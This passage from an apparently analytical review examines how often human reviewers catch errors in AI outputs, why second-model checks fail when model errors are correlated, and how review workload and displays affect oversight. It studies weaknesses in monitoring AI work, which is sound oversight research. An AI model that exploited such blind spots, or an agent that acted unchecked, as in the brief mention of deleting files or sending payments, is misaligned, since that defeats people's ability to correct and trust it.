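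The order of the tasks may matter too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct output came in between. If this effect is real, an obvious error makes people careful for only the next item in a batch. But the second figure comes from six people, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty (participants fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest). The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for difficulty, which they call suggestive. Across all the tasks, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before seeing an obvious one as after (39% and 40%).

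The main measure counts repaired defects, so it does not give a false-alarm rate. Each task had only one defect, so the measure also cannot show how finding one defect affects finding another in the same code.

### Sets with many errors

In another experiment, radiologists received wrong advice much more often. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, each with an AI suggestion for its BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

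The radiologists were bad at catching wrong suggestions even though nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong and the correct evidence was in front of them, so rarity can't be the only reason people miss errors in AI outputs. But the experiment can't show whether 12 errors in a set are harder to catch than three, because every radiologist saw the same proportion of wrong suggestions and each suggestion was about a separate case.

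In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) varied the number of errors per item, though they aimed to build a test for software that scores radiology reports. They had a language model rewrite 100 chest and abdominal CT reports into three versions each and plant zero to seven errors in every version. For each version, two radiologists from a group of four read it next to the original report and logged the errors they found, without knowing which errors the model had planted.

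| Errors planted | Versions | Average errors logged per reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 84 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 100 | 4.2 |

The number of errors people logged was 70% to 84% of the number planted. If the average number planted was near the middle of each range, this ratio was highest for reports with one or two errors and lowest for those with five to seven. This is consistent with people missing a larger share of errors when there are more of them.

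These ratios don't prove this, because Corbière and colleagues didn't match the logged errors to the planted ones, so the ratios are not detection rates. A radiologist who logged three errors may have found two planted ones and objected to something else. Someone reading a report full of errors may also log two related errors as one. But false alarms were rare, with only three errors logged in 32 readings of the versions that had none planted.

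The radiologists also had the advantage of a correct report to compare each version with, which reviewers of AI drafts usually lack. The planted errors were all meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged as significant. They rated 83% of invented findings insignificant in the versions with the fewest planted errors and 65% in those with the most. A reviewer may take an error more seriously when the rest of the report is also bad, or the model may have invented worse findings when it had to plant more errors.

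Unlike the visual-search experiments, the experiments in this section don't compare how often people catch the same error when it appears alone and when it appears with others. It therefore remains an open question whether other errors affect how often people catch a given error in AI outputs.

### Mistakes in the plan and slips in the typing

People missed about as many errors in office work before AI assistants existed. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, collected 44 spreadsheets in which students had projected a company's income from a written description. The students had accidentally made 97 errors, about two per spreadsheet. Other students then inspected one spreadsheet each, without knowing whether it had any errors, and found 54 of the 97 (56%).

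Inspectors found 48% of the *planning errors*, where the person who built the spreadsheet had the wrong idea of what to calculate, and 69% of the *execution errors*, where they had the right idea but entered it wrongly. Of the 97 errors, 81 were planning errors. The percentages are approximate because the paper's figures don't fully agree with each other (it gives the number of inspectors as both 44 and 33). Still, it makes sense that planning errors were harder to find, since a mistyped number can look odd by itself, while a formula that correctly carries out the wrong plan looks fine unless the inspector works out what it should have been.

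The errors that people missed in the agents' work resemble planning errors. The arithmetic in the aquarium calculation may have been correct for a family from another state. In the later Magentic-UI studies, several participants defended wrong answers by saying that the agent's steps seemed reasonable, and many checked the arithmetic but missed errors elsewhere.

Aurigemma and Panko also describe an experiment by Anderson, who planted 15 errors in one spreadsheet and had 65 people inspect it. They found 37% of the errors on average. Detection rates for individual errors ranged from 58% for a formula that left out a variable to 2% for a date problem. The rate was 38% for a formula that added when it should have multiplied and 15% for a number stored as text. The difference between 37% for 15 errors and 56% for about two doesn't show that more errors lower detection, because the errors, spreadsheets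 and inspectors were all different. A few nearly invisible errors would also be enough to lower Anderson's average.

### When the amount of work doubles

Office workers who review AI output at their own pace may be more careful than people in an experiment, or they may be too busy to take more care. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they are added. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

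By the tenth month, output per developer had nearly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviewers soon reviewed more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later *reverted*, or undid, and the rate of fixes after merging both stayed flat.

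Flat revert rates may look like evidence that reviewers missed no more errors than before, but a revert only happens if several things go wrong and then right:

share reverted = share with an error × share of those that review misses × share of those that someone notices later × share of those that someone reverts

Suppose that 5% of changes contain a serious error, reviewers miss 40% of these errors, and developers later notice half of the missed errors and revert every change where they notice one. The revert rate is then 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1% of changes. Now suppose that busy reviewers miss 70% of the errors, and busy developers later notice only two-sevenths of the missed ones. The revert rate is still 1%, but the number of errors that get past review has risen from 20 to 35 per thousand changes. If the number of changes also doubles, 70 errors get past review in the time that it used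 to take for 20.

The rate would also have stayed flat if AI wrote better code, or if the automated reviewers caught the errors that people no longer did. We can't tell these possibilities apart, because He and colleagues had no independent count of the errors present. Errors in changes merged in early 2026 also had little time to surface before the data ended.

Studies of other projects report very different rates of human review for AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests by people working with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merges almost no pull requests without review, whether people or agents wrote them. Both can be true because the second figure gives every project equal weight. If nine projects review all 10 of their changes and a tenth merges 900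 without review, 91% of all changes go unreviewed, but the median project reviews everything. Projects that do skip reviews seem to consider the risk, since they merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, which the paper takes as a sign that they were paying less attention. It could also mean that the code was longer and more repetitive, or that automated reviewers had already made the obvious comments. The decline also occurred in changes written without AI. The review rate was about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests made with AI than for others, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor.

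All these field studies measure workload and visible activity, so none gives a detection rate. Older research suggests that workload affects detection. Aurigemma and Panko report that inspectors can cover only 100 to 200 lines of code an hour before their detection rate falls rapidly, and that the standard inspection method therefore limits a session to about 100 statements. A developer who reviews twice as many changes in the same day will probably exceed that pace more often.

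### Clearer displays and false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' other two studies tested whether a better display helps people find an agent's errors. In the second study, 12 people judged answers that an agent running on GPT-4o had already given. They saw one of three summaries beside the full record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, or a *specification*, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, the researchers compared the original interface with a new one that included the specification. Twelve other people each judged eight answers, four per interface, from an agent running on GPT-5, a leading model at the time. Half of the answers were wrong.

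| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Second study: flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 12 |
| Second study: text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2 of 12 |
| Second study: specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0 of 12 |
| Third study: original interface | 13 of 24 (54%) | 2 of 24 |
| Third study: new interface | 13 of 24 (54%) | 0 of 24 |

The figures for the second study are rough, because each summary came with different tasks and people could sometimes answer correctly that they had too little information. The third study was better balanced. Overall accuracy was 73% with the original interface and 77% with the new one. The counts in the table are calculated from the study's published averages. By those counts, people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole improvement came from two fewer false alarms.

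The new interface did help people catch errors faster, in 230 seconds on average compared with 271 with the original. It also raised the average confidence of people who missed errors from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, but with 11 misses with each interface, that difference is only just distinguishable from chance.

A plausible reason for the extra confidence is that the researchers filled in the list of requirements from the agent's own record. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the list showed a green tick beside it. The list and the record then agreed because both relied on the same mistaken claim.

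### A second model as a checker

Another aid is a model that looks for errors and flags them for a person. Studies of these checkers mostly test the software alone. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in scientific papers, and its AI checker found 60% of them. In a separate set of 60 papers, people examined all 316 of the checker's flags and confirmed 263 (83%) as real mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, single systems caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases they all missed, the researcher had deleted something from the paper.

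Looking things up may be what makes a checker useful. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts with one wrong figure in each and limited how many figures it could check against the source. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. (The paper stresses that this says nothing directly about people.)

False alarms are a serious problem when errors are rare. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for errors in 1,000 radiology reports. A version that checked its work in three passes sent 88 reports to people for review, while a simpler version sent 192. The three-pass version's flags were more than twice as likely to be right, and it detected errors about as well.

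But people don't always agree on whether a flag is right. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) had two radiologists judge 50 flags for each of four kinds of error:

| Kind of error flagged | Both radiologists confirmed it | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly added or missing "no" | 24% | 62% |
| Change since the last scan | 30% | 92% |
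| Left and right confused | 60% | 76% |
| Transcription | 84% | 96% |

The two radiologists disagreed about 31 of the 50 flags for changes since the last scan. Between 8% and 70% of the checker's flags for that kind of error could be false alarms, depending on whose judgement is used.

Nobody can work out the effect on human misses from these figures alone, because it depends on what people do with the flags. Suppose that a reviewer working alone finds 55% of errors and a checker flags 60%. If the reviewer still reads everything, accepts every correct flag and misses different errors from the checker, they find

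1 − 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.82,

or 82% between them. If the reviewer looks only at the flagged passages and wrongly rejects one correct flag in ten, they find 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, which is no better than working without the checker. The air traffic controllers who had only a highlighter seem to have fallen into something like the second pattern.

An AI checker can also add work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after software projects adopted an AI code reviewer, their maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests.

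Results on planted errors can also make a checker look better than it is. Aurigemma and Panko describe a test of spreadsheet-checking programs on 17 planted errors, in which the best program scored 84%. They then had five students run two other checking programs on the 44 spreadsheets with natural errors. The programs usefully flagged an error in five of 970 opportunities. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the students used only the flagging functions, and other researchers have used such tools to find most of the errors they reported in real business spreadsheets. Still, planning errors often leave nothing that software can detect.

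Dissanayake and colleagues propose, but haven't yet tested, a different aid that would show reviewers what the passing tests do and don't establish and which requirements nobody has tested. In the billing task, it might have listed refunds as untested, and the participant would have known which example to try.

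## Do the findings carry over to reviewing batches of AI outputs?

Some of the findings probably carry over, but nobody has tested this directly. The effects described so far come mostly from people watching gauges, flying simulators or searching images. A *batch* is a set of separate outputs that one reviewer checks together, such as 100 invoice summaries written by a language model. Whether an effect from a control room also occurs in batch review depends on whether its cause is present there.

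### How the two tasks differ

| | Operator watching a plant | Reviewer checking a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Events set it | The reviewer sets it, up to a deadline |
| Spare sources | Several gauges may measure one tank | Often one output per document, plus the document itself |
| Change over time | A missed fault usually gets worse | A wrong text stays as it is |
| Possible faults | Mostly known from the plant's design | Open-ended |
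| Feedback | The tank overflows | Often none, or months later |

Some of these differences make the reviewer's job harder. A pilot whose altimeter has frozen gets another clue when the aircraft climbs, but a wrong total in a summary doesn't become easier to notice over time. The reviewer also has no list of known faults to work from, and so has to think of what might be wrong.

On the other hand, a text keeps its clues. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through, and later steps built on it, so one early error acted as a common cause for several others. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A person reading the finished record could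 have found that evidence. (A language model did the annotation, though, and it knew that every run had failed, which makes clues easier to spot.)

The two tasks aren't strictly separate. Someone supervising three agents that are still working is more like a plant operator than like a person reading yesterday's summaries.

### A second model as the cross-check

Of the effects in the earlier sections, the harm from a failed cross-check should carry over most readily, because it doesn't depend on time pressure or physical instruments. It can occur when a reviewer relies on a second source and the same fault affects both sources. If a model misreads an invoice, the invoice itself is unchanged, so a reviewer who opens it can still check the model's output against it. But opening every original takes time, so an office may have a second model check the first instead.

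People seem to take agreement between AI systems as a sign that the answer is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with advice from two AIs. Teams that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. The gap probably overstates the effect of agreement, since the overall figure seems to include questions on which neither AI gave wrong advice.

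In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict things such as a stranger's income, then showed them predictions from a panel of one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Participants relied too much on panels that largely agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. The researchers controlled panel size but not how far the AIs agreed, so cases with unanimous advice may have differed from the others in other ways.

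Participants in both experiments had their own answer before they saw any advice. Reviewers of AI output usually see the output first and may be easier to mislead. If reviewers who saw a second model give the same wrong answer caught as many errors as reviewers who saw only one model's answer, that would be evidence against the findings carrying over.

### How often different models make the same mistake

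A second model is an independent check only if it tends to be right when the first is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models, because a tempting wrong option would attract people too.

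The pattern looks stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026). On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the 305 multiple-choice questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of the hardest questions were unfair, such as those about a document the models never received.

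Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three recent leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each had to choose the better of two responses on 400 pairs with a known right choice. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With an 8% error rate, two such models are both wrong on

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048,

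or 4.8% of pairs, against 0.6% if their errors were independent. When the first model is wrong, the second is therefore wrong too about 60% of the time. By the design-effect formula, the three models together are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent judges.

A weaker model can be more independent and still be a poor checker. The correlation between the leading models and smaller open-weight ones (models that anyone can download) was only 0.07, but the smaller models were right on just 66% of pairs. These figures imply the following for 100 outputs of which eight are wrong, if a person looks at every output on which the two models disagree:

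| Second model | Wrong outputs it picks out | Correct outputs it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 3.2 of 8 | 3.2 of 92 |
| A smaller open-weight model | 4.4 of 8 | 30.4 of 92 |

The smaller model finds about one more error, at the price of 27 more false alarms.

Adding more models helps less than adding independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate logically. Together, the nine were worth about two independent votes because they often made the same errors. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. "Right" here means agreeing with most of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

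Models' errors can be highly correlated without a shared flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from three developers on 568 forecasting questions. Good forecasters who shared no training data would also have correlated errors, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), by contrast, four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 hard science questions and none of 530 maths problems. Two of the six answers were correct but in a different format. On another question, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram. A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so models that make independent errors rarely arrive at the same number. A second model is therefore probably a better check on a calculated figure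 than on a choice between a few options or a matter of convention.

Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested how well AI models found errors in 30 programs and documents, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the programs and documents together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the different model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from a better reviewer and have little to do with independence. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

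### Detectors that share a wrong label

One recent experiment varies how many indications are wrong at once, but the investigators are AI systems, not people. In Zhang (2026), *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, language models used reports from four detectors to classify network connections as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. Zhang replaced the reports of up to three detectors with the same false label, which the paper calls "the hardest case for consensus". For example, the altered reports would all label an attack as harmless.

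The table gives the share of connections classified correctly when the same detectors stayed corrupted for a whole block. Declining to answer counts as an error.

| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 71% | 31% | 0% |
| Language model with the detectors only | 100% | 72% | 29% | 7% |
| Language model with an independent check | 100% | 100% | 91% | 87% |
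| Fixed rule with an independent check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The independent check compared each connection's raw data with known examples, a comparison the corrupted detectors couldn't influence. Without this check, when one or two detectors were corrupted, models that failed to classify a connection correctly usually declined to answer instead of giving the false label. When three were corrupted, they gave the false label about half the time.

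People may well behave differently from the models tested, which were small (3 to 14 billion parameters) and much weaker than today's leading ones. A human analyst might also remember that two detectors had been wrong the week before. The top row of the table still applies to people, because anyone who simply counts votes will get the same result. An outside source should also help people, provided it is accurate. When Zhang mislabelled 5% to 30% of the known examples, the system repeated the errors of its own check and even overruled four correct detectors.

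### Does distrust spread through a batch?

System-wide trust should be common in batch review because one model usually wrote all the outputs, and reviewers see no sign that some come from a worse source than others. A reviewer who finds an error in one summary also has more reason to distrust the rest than an operator who finds a fault in one of several separate gauges, because the same model may have repeated its mistake.

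But reviewers first have to learn that an output was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer tricky questions, then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time.

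The questions were hard to check by thinking alone. In a trial of the materials, students got 47% right, when guessing would give 50%. A reviewer who has the original invoice can use it to find out whether an output is right, so whether the findings carry over depends on how often she opens it. To test whether distrust of one output spreads to the others, researchers could tell some reviewers that one output in the batch is wrong and see whether they then check the others more often.

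### What happens after a reviewer finds an error

Second-target misses should appear mainly within a single long output. A reviewer who finds a wrong figure on page 2 of a report might send the report back without reading page 9. The effect should be weaker between outputs because each new output starts a new search, like the repeated searches that helped people in the laboratory. The finding would not carry over to text if reviewers caught an error on page 9 just as often when page 2 also had one as when it didn't.

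The case for transfer is weakest for cognitive lock-up. A second wrong summary doesn't get worse while the reviewer corrects the first, so leaving it for later does no harm unless time runs out. Suppose she has 100 minutes for 20 summaries. If she spends 30 minutes on one bad summary, she has about 3.7 minutes for each of the others instead of five. Lock-up would then appear as hurried checking near the end of the batch. The full effect could return if she were supervising agents that could send a payment or delete a file while she was busy elsewhere. If reviewers with a tight deadline put difficult errors aside and came back to them, that would be evidence against transfer.

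### A sample of 20 from a batch of 100

Suppose that 5 of 100 invoice summaries are wrong, and a reviewer checks 20 chosen at random. When she sees an error, she has a 50% chance of recognising it, which is close to the rates people achieved in the recent experiments on AI agents' work. The chance that all five errors are among the 80 summaries she doesn't check is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32,

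so her sample contains at least one error 68% of the time. How often she catches one depends on how the errors are related. If she recognises each error independently, she misses a sample with one error half of the time, a sample with two a quarter of the time, and so on. Averaged over the possible samples, she catches at least one error 41% of the time. If all five are of one kind, which she either recognises or doesn't, the chance is 0.68 × 0.5 = 34%.

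| | Recognises each independently | All five of one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Catches at least one in the sample | 41% | 34% |
| Average number caught in the sample | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Catches at least one if she checks all 100 | 97% | 50% |
| Average found if one catch makes her check the other 80 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Finds all five that way | 2% | 34% |

A reviewer is more likely to miss every error when the errors are all of the same kind, and reading more summaries can't fix this. If the model has left out a discount that she doesn't know about, she'll miss all five errors. A second reviewer who knows about the discount would help more than a larger sample.

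Catching one error helps much more when the errors are of the same kind, because it can expose the others. If the reviewer sees that the model took the total before tax on one supplier's invoices, she can check that supplier's other invoices without rereading the whole batch. This works only if she asks why the summary was wrong and the cause gives her something to search for. If she only corrects that figure, she will miss the errors outside the sample she checked.

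### Planning with a fixed correction rate

Managers who plan a review process often assume that people correct a fixed share of the errors they see. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated such a process for SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. States where errors reach 6% of payments will soon have to pay part of the programme's cost. In the simulation, an AI flags possible mistakes and a person checks each flag before the payment goes out.

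The main version assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that people correct 80% of the real errors it flags, each independently of the others. The simulation also covers human correction rates of 60% and 100%. Of the 27 states and districts that start at or above 6%, checking only the AI's flags brings 17 below 6% when people correct 60% of flagged errors, 19 when they correct 80%, and 21 when they correct 100%. Searching the unflagged cases afterwards raises these counts to 24, 26 and 27. The plan therefore looks fairly safe even if people are worse at correcting errors than expected.

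That safety is less certain if the correction rate depends on how many errors arrive together. Suppose people correct 80% of flagged errors when errors mostly arrive alone and 60% when they mostly arrive in groups. One state starts at 7% with isolated errors, and another starts at 12% with grouped ones. For simplicity, suppose the AI can detect every kind of error.

| | Planned with the average rate, 70% | With each state's own rate |
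|---|---|---|
| State starting at 7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| State starting at 12% | 5.3% | 6.2% |

The plan puts both states below the limit, but the second stays above it. An average rate hides the problem because people do worst in the state with the most to correct.

A common cause also makes the number of corrected errors less predictable. Chohlas-Wood assumes an AI could detect programming errors and faulty computer-generated changes to many cases at once, among other errors. If people correct 1,000 flagged errors independently at a rate of 80%, the total will nearly always be between 775 and 825. If all 1,000 come from one programming error that reviewers either understand or don't, there is an 80% chance of correcting all of them and a 20% chance of correcting none. The average is 800 in both scenarios. The fixed rate can also be too pessimistic, because someone who traces the programming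 error can have it fixed at the source, which also corrects cases the AI never flagged.

The simulated procedure also builds in something like a second-target miss, because reviewers check the flag in a flagged case but don't search the rest of it. In an alternative version where they also search the rest, all 27 states and districts get below the limit, though usually at a higher cost.

### An experiment to separate number, agreement and common cause

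An experiment with invoices could vary these three things separately. Each reviewer would get batches of 24 invoices, with the total according to one AI system and a second system's total beside it. One particular invoice, the target, would have a wrong total from the first system in every batch with errors. The main measure would be how often reviewers report that error, so the error itself stays the same while its surroundings change:

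| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Number | The target is the only invoice that the first system gets wrong, or one of three, or one of six |
| Agreement | On those invoices, the second system gives the same wrong total or a different wrong total |
| Common cause | The wrong invoices all have one confusing layout, or each has its own unrelated problem |

Agreement describes whether the two totals for one invoice match, and common cause describes whether errors on different invoices have the same source, so neither determines the other. For example, a confusing layout could make one system leave out the tax and the other add a deposit twice, giving errors that share a cause but produce different totals. A batch with only one wrong invoice can't have a cause that links several, so there are ten possible combinations (two with one wrong invoice, four with three, and four with six).

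The unrelated problems would have to be as hard to spot as the layout problem. The researchers could check this beforehand by testing each problem alone. In every batch, the second system should also be wrong on a few invoices that the first got right. Otherwise, reviewers would learn that any disagreement means an error in the first system's total. Adding ten error-free batches to the ten others would lower the first system's error rate to about 8% of invoices, which is still higher than in many real jobs but low enough that reviewers wouldn't expect an error in every batch.

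To find a ten-point difference around a detection rate of 50%, the researchers would need roughly 390 reviewers if each completed every combination. They would need fewer if people who catch the target in one batch tend to catch it in others. Each reviewer would see a different target invoice in each batch, so that nobody could remember the answer, and the researchers would rotate the invoices between combinations.

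If the number of errors matters by itself, reviewers should detect the target at different rates with one wrong invoice and with six, whether or not the wrong invoices share a layout. If finding one error exposes others of its kind, detection should rise with the number of errors only when the wrong invoices share a layout. If matching wrong totals mislead people, detection should be lower when the totals match, even if the target is the only wrong invoice. The researchers should also record the order in which reviewers report errors, how often reviewers reject correct totals, and what reviewers think went wrong. They could tell half of the reviewers at the start that both systems run on the same model, to test whether people take a common cause into account when they know about it.
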